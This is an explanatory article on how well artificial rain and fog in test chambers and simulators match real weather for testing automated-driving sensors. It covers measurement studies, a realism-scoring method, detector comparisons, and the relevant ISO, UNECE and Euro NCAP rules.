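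The French public agency Cerema runs PAVIN, an enclosed chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2.2 metres high. *Test Sites*, a guide to sensor recordings from both facilities, reports that PAVIN can produce fog with a visibility of 10 to 1,000 metres and rain of 10 to 180 mm/h. A rate of 120 mm/h corresponds to the peak of a severe European thunderstorm.

ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in bad weather, used both sites because CARISSMA offers longer distances and PAVIN offers heavier rain. Xia and colleagues report the project's rain measurements.

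| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A sensor that works at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting has been tested in only about 31 mm/h of rain. The same setting at PAVIN gives a quarter more rain. The error changes with the setting, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix it. Raising CARISSMA's setting from 10 to 50 mm/h multiplies the rain by 3.6 instead of 5.

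PAVIN's operators calculate the average rainfall from the pump's flow rate and the area the water falls on, then adjust the pump to keep that average steady. This controls the total amount of water but not where it lands. At CARISSMA, wind also moves the rain. With the system set to 10 mm/h, Raisuddin and colleagues found between 8 and 14 mm/h out to 80 metres from the sensors and less than 2 mm/h beyond that. The beam of a lidar aimed at the farthest target, 109 metres away, therefore passed through 80 metres of rain and almost 30 metres of nearly dry air, and the target hardly got wet.

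Raisuddin and colleagues also say the average intensities match the settings. That is hard to reconcile with the 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h in the table, unless the two sets of figures come from different days or different parts of the track.

### Matching sprayed rain to real rain

Even a correct rainfall rate doesn't fully describe what a camera or lidar is exposed to, because it measures the water reaching the ground rather than the drops in the air. If each cubic metre of air contains 1,000 drops, each 1 millimetre across and falling at its natural speed of about 4 metres per second, the rainfall rate is about 7.5 mm/h. At half that speed, the same rate requires 2,000 drops per cubic metre, so a lidar pulse hits twice as many.

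The speed of natural rain is especially hard to reproduce under a low ceiling. A 3-millimetre drop released at rest 2.2 metres above the floor would land at about 5.6 metres per second, compared with about 8 metres per second in natural rain. Nozzles can make up some of the difference by pushing the water downwards.

Xia and colleagues developed a way to match the artificial rain on a test lane to the real rain it corresponds to. They tested it in a single-lane facility with overhead nozzles, at the setting labelled "drizzle". They measured the rain at 45 points, five across and nine along, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At each point, a laser instrument counted the drops and sorted them into a table of 32 sizes by 32 speeds.

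They compared the sprayed rain with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, which the same kind of instrument had collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. For each of the 45 points, the program selects real samples with nearly the same rainfall rate, averages their tables and measures how closely the sprayed rain's table resembles the average. This gives a *realism score*, which is close to 1 for a near-perfect match. The program lowers the score if the sprayed rain contains combinations of drop size and speed that don't occur in the real samples.

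The sprayed rain contained many small, slow drops. Larger drops fell faster at some points, as they do in nature, but at others size and speed were only weakly related, perhaps because the nozzles broke the water into a fine mist.

A car crosses many points in the rain field, so Xia and colleagues combine the measurements along each path. The *equivalent rainfall* is an average that gives more weight to points with realistic drops:

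equivalent rainfall = Σ (realism score × local rainfall) / Σ realism score

If one point has 10 mm/h of rain and a realism score of 0.6, and another has 16 mm/h and a score of 0.2, the equivalent rainfall is 11.5 mm/h, whereas the plain average is 13 mm/h. The second output is the uncertainty, which starts from the variation in rainfall along the path. The program widens it if the drops are unrealistic, and widens it again if a lidar responds differently than it does in real rain. The third output is the average realism score for the path.

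To check the lidar response, the team placed a dummy 20 metres from the sensor. They compared the number and brightness of the lidar points on it with those in 728 recordings made in real rain with the same model of lidar and the same kind of dummy.

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
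| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

On Path IV, a tester would treat the sprayed rain as real rain of about 11.5 mm/h. The rain's variation along the path gives an uncertainty of 0.18 mm/h, which the two corrections raise to 0.31 mm/h. The score of 0.43 indicates that the drops still differ considerably from natural ones.

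Paths II and V are less than 2 metres apart, yet Path II gets two and a half times as much rain. All six paths get far more than drizzle. The heaviest rain, near the middle of the lane, has the least realistic drops. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than in real rain. Realistic drops didn't guarantee realistic lidar data, so both the drops and the lidar data need to be checked.

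Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, but the case for Path VI is weaker than it appears because its rainfall values are interpolated from Paths IV and V, which lie on either side of it. Averaging two uneven paths cancels out some of their peaks and dips, so rainfall along Path VI may look more even than it would if measured directly.

The published uncertainties also look too small. Rainfall along Path IV has a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h, so nine independent measurements would give a standard error of about 0.63 mm/h, not 0.18. The calculation may have treated interpolated values as additional measurements. The range of rainfall that the car encounters is also several times wider than "± 0.31" might suggest to a tester.

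The study covers one facility at one setting, and its real-rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, so it can't show whether a sprayed cloudburst resembles a real one. Xia and colleagues review other lidar tests that give reason for caution. In artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm/h, the number of lidar points on a target fell at medium and high rates but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops.

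### Sprayed rain compared with software-made rain

Raisuddin and colleagues also simulated CARISSMA's rain in software, using a physical model to add rain at 10, 25 and 50 mm/h to lidar recordings from the dry track. They then tested two programs that detect raindrops in lidar data so that the drops can be removed. DSOR is a statistical filter that flags points unusually far from their neighbours, and 3D-OutDet is a neural network trained on labelled examples.

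The score is the number of points a program correctly marks as rain, divided by the number that either the program or the labels mark as rain. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | DSOR, software rain | DSOR, sprayed rain | 3D-OutDet, software rain | 3D-OutDet, sprayed rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 55.0 | 16.5 | 99.99 | 96.8 |
| 25 mm/h | 68.9 | 29.5 | 99.99 | 93.9 |
| 50 mm/h | 78.3 | 19.1 | 99.99 | 94.9 |

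At 50 mm/h, DSOR detected 99.6 per cent of the software-generated drops but only 39 per cent of the sprayed ones. The software drops were probably more isolated, and DSOR detects drops by their isolation. A developer who had tested DSOR only on software rain would have expected it to detect almost every sprayed drop.

Raisuddin and colleagues say that sprayed rain is closer to natural rain than software-simulated rain is. This is plausible, but their comparison includes no natural rain, so it shows only that the two artificial kinds differ. Some of the difference may come from the amount of water, since ROADVIEW measured about 31 mm/h at CARISSMA's 50 mm/h setting. The labels may also contribute, because the labelling program counted every point above the road as rain unless it belonged to a known object.

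The sensors and the objects stood still in all these recordings, so the recordings don't show how rain hits the windscreen of a moving car or how other vehicles throw up spray.

### The same check for rain made by software

A simulator with a virtual rain gauge could use the method of Xia and colleagues. The gauge would record the size and speed of every drop that passes through a small horizontal area in one simulated minute. It would produce the same kind of table as the laser instrument, along with a rainfall rate in mm/h.

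Programs that render rain from a rainfall rate already calculate the drops, so adding a gauge should be fairly easy. A gauge would also give CARLA's rain setting a unit, which it lacks. CARLA's drops all fall at about 10 metres per second, a flaw that the gauge would reveal because the drops would fill only one or two of the 32 speed columns.

For the sensor check, a team would record a dummy at a known distance in measured real rain, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the camera and lidar data. The check has to cover every sensor the driving system uses. A simulator that leaves the lidar data unchanged in rain would fail.

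Software can spread simulated rain perfectly evenly, so variation in the rain along the path would be a poor measure of the simulation's uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty would come from errors in the model, which repeated runs would reproduce. Measuring these errors requires comparing the simulation with real rain at several rates.

Image generators don't calculate individual drops, so a virtual gauge can't count them. A tester could still look for the real rainfall rate at which a detector performs equally badly, but should compare results by object size and distance as well as by overall score. The CascadeRS rain described earlier matched the overall score in real rain, but it made the detector miss different objects than real rain did.

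### What the ISO standards cover

A camera that misses a pedestrian in heavy rain may be working as its manufacturer intended. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers unreasonable risk from such *functional insufficiencies*. These occur when the specification is inadequate, for example because it never mentions spray from lorries, or when the system doesn't perform well enough despite not being broken, such as a detector that fails in spray.

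The 2022 edition is still the published version, but ISO intends to replace it with a second edition, which was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO 34502 (2022) sets out a framework for evaluating safety with defined scenarios. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), explains how to specify an operational design domain. According to Xia and colleagues, both standards treat weather, visibility and road surface condition as key parts of a test's description.

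A manufacturer could use ISO 34503 to state that its system works in rain of up to 25 mm/h. But the standard's final draft excluded both basic test procedures for such conditions and requirements for monitoring them during driving. An assessor would therefore have to ask separately how the manufacturer produced and measured the 25 mm/h. Tests at CARISSMA's 25 mm/h setting would support a claim of only about 17 mm/h.

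More specific rules are in development. An ISO group is working on test methods for sensors in bad weather, including rain, building on a draft standard for testing car lidars. ASAM, which maintains the OpenSCENARIO format, has a project on describing the quality of simulations but had not released a standard from it by October 2026.

### Virtual tests as evidence for approval

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations, has guidelines called the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) that combine virtual tests with tests on tracks and public roads. As Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise them, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual results with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about conditions that the comparison did not cover.

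For rain, this means agreement at 10 and 30 mm/h isn't enough to support a virtual result at 80 mm/h. The manufacturer would have to argue that no new effect appears between 30 and 80 mm/h, such as water covering the lens faster than the wiper can clear it. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles also includes a credibility assessment for virtual tests.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, also accepts some virtual tests. Its protocol includes checks of the simulation model and physical repeats of some tests. It allows idealised perception, meaning that the driving software can receive the true positions of other road users instead of detecting them. Such a test can show that a car brakes correctly once its software has an obstacle's position, but a car that passes could still fail to detect the obstacle in rain. As Lambertenghi and colleagues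 point out, the test doesn't establish that perception is robust.

A comparison with real rain that is used as evidence for approval may no longer apply if the company retrains its detector or replaces the simulator's rain model. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest recording which comparison supports which claim, so that engineers know which comparisons to repeat after a change.

### False confidence and false alarms in fog

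A fog test shows how false confidence and false alarms arise. Suppose a car that relies on its lidar is travelling at 90 km/h in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and a dark, broken-down car is standing ahead. The moving car needs about 70 metres to stop, given a one-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared.

If the simulator adds fog to the camera images but not to the lidar data, the simulated lidar detects the dark car 100 metres away and the simulated car stops in time. In real fog of this density, the lidar in the earlier example detects a dark surface only up to 43 metres away, so the real car would crash despite passing the simulated test.

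A simulation can also produce the opposite error, a false alarm. A simulated camera-based car may drive into a lorry 10 metres ahead because simulated fog like Automold's hides it, even though the lorry would keep about four fifths of its contrast in real fog of the same density.

A team has to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track to find out how often each error occurs. The following numbers are invented.

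| 100 fog scenarios | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 80 | 6 |
| Fails in the simulator | 4 | 10 |

The two methods agree in 90 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator missed 6 of the 16 real failures, or 38 per cent. The overall agreement rate is high despite these misses because most of the scenarios were easy.

The team could require the simulated car to stop at least 5 metres before the obstacle instead of just avoiding it. That might reduce missed failures from 6 to 2 but raise false alarms from 4 to 19. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria appropriate where false confidence has more serious consequences than false alarms, provided the report also states how many false alarms the criteria cause. They call for shared sets of paired simulated and physical tests that include the full table of results and separate routine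 scenarios from those close to the limit.

### What 235 studies measured

Published research rarely traces a simulation error through to a wrong test result. An October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues analysed 235 studies on the reality gap, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 222 (94 per cent) report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating a way to reduce it, and 132 include a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality.

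They sorted the measurements into four main families.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Of the 61 studies that combined families, nine used at least three, and three of those used all four. Sensor data alone may show that a detector responds to simulated fog as it would to real fog, but not whether the car would brake in time, and collision counts alone may show a difference without explaining it.

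To show that an error in simulated fog matters, a study would have to change only that error and check whether the detections, the braking and finally the verdict change. Measuring several things is not enough by itself. It is unclear from the review how many studies did this. A large error in the picture may have no effect on driving, but if the car was barely going to stop in time, even a small delay can turn a pass into a collision.

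The 235 reviewed studies did little physical testing of weather, and only three used a chamber with artificial rain, fog or spray. The review includes only peer-reviewed work in English published since 2018, so companies may have made better, unpublished comparisons. Outsiders would also have trouble checking much of the published work, since 80 per cent of the studies report no public code, data or other test material.

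### What the US investigation asks for

The US investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was still open in July 2026. The regulator asked for detection distances together with visibility ranges, and a useful weather test would report both.

Those two numbers can be compared directly with the stopping distance. A system that detects a stationary car at 50 metres when visibility is 100 metres is driving too fast at 90 km/h, because it needs 70 metres to stop. At 70 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it needs about 46 metres and can just stop in time.

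Measuring detection distance alone doesn't show whether the system detects that its view is degraded and warns the driver. A simulation would have to reproduce the onset of glare, fog or dust. It would also have to report how far away the system could still detect objects when it gave the warning, and whether the driver then had enough time to take over. Track tests with measured fog could check the fog results, but low sun and blowing dust would need separate test conditions.
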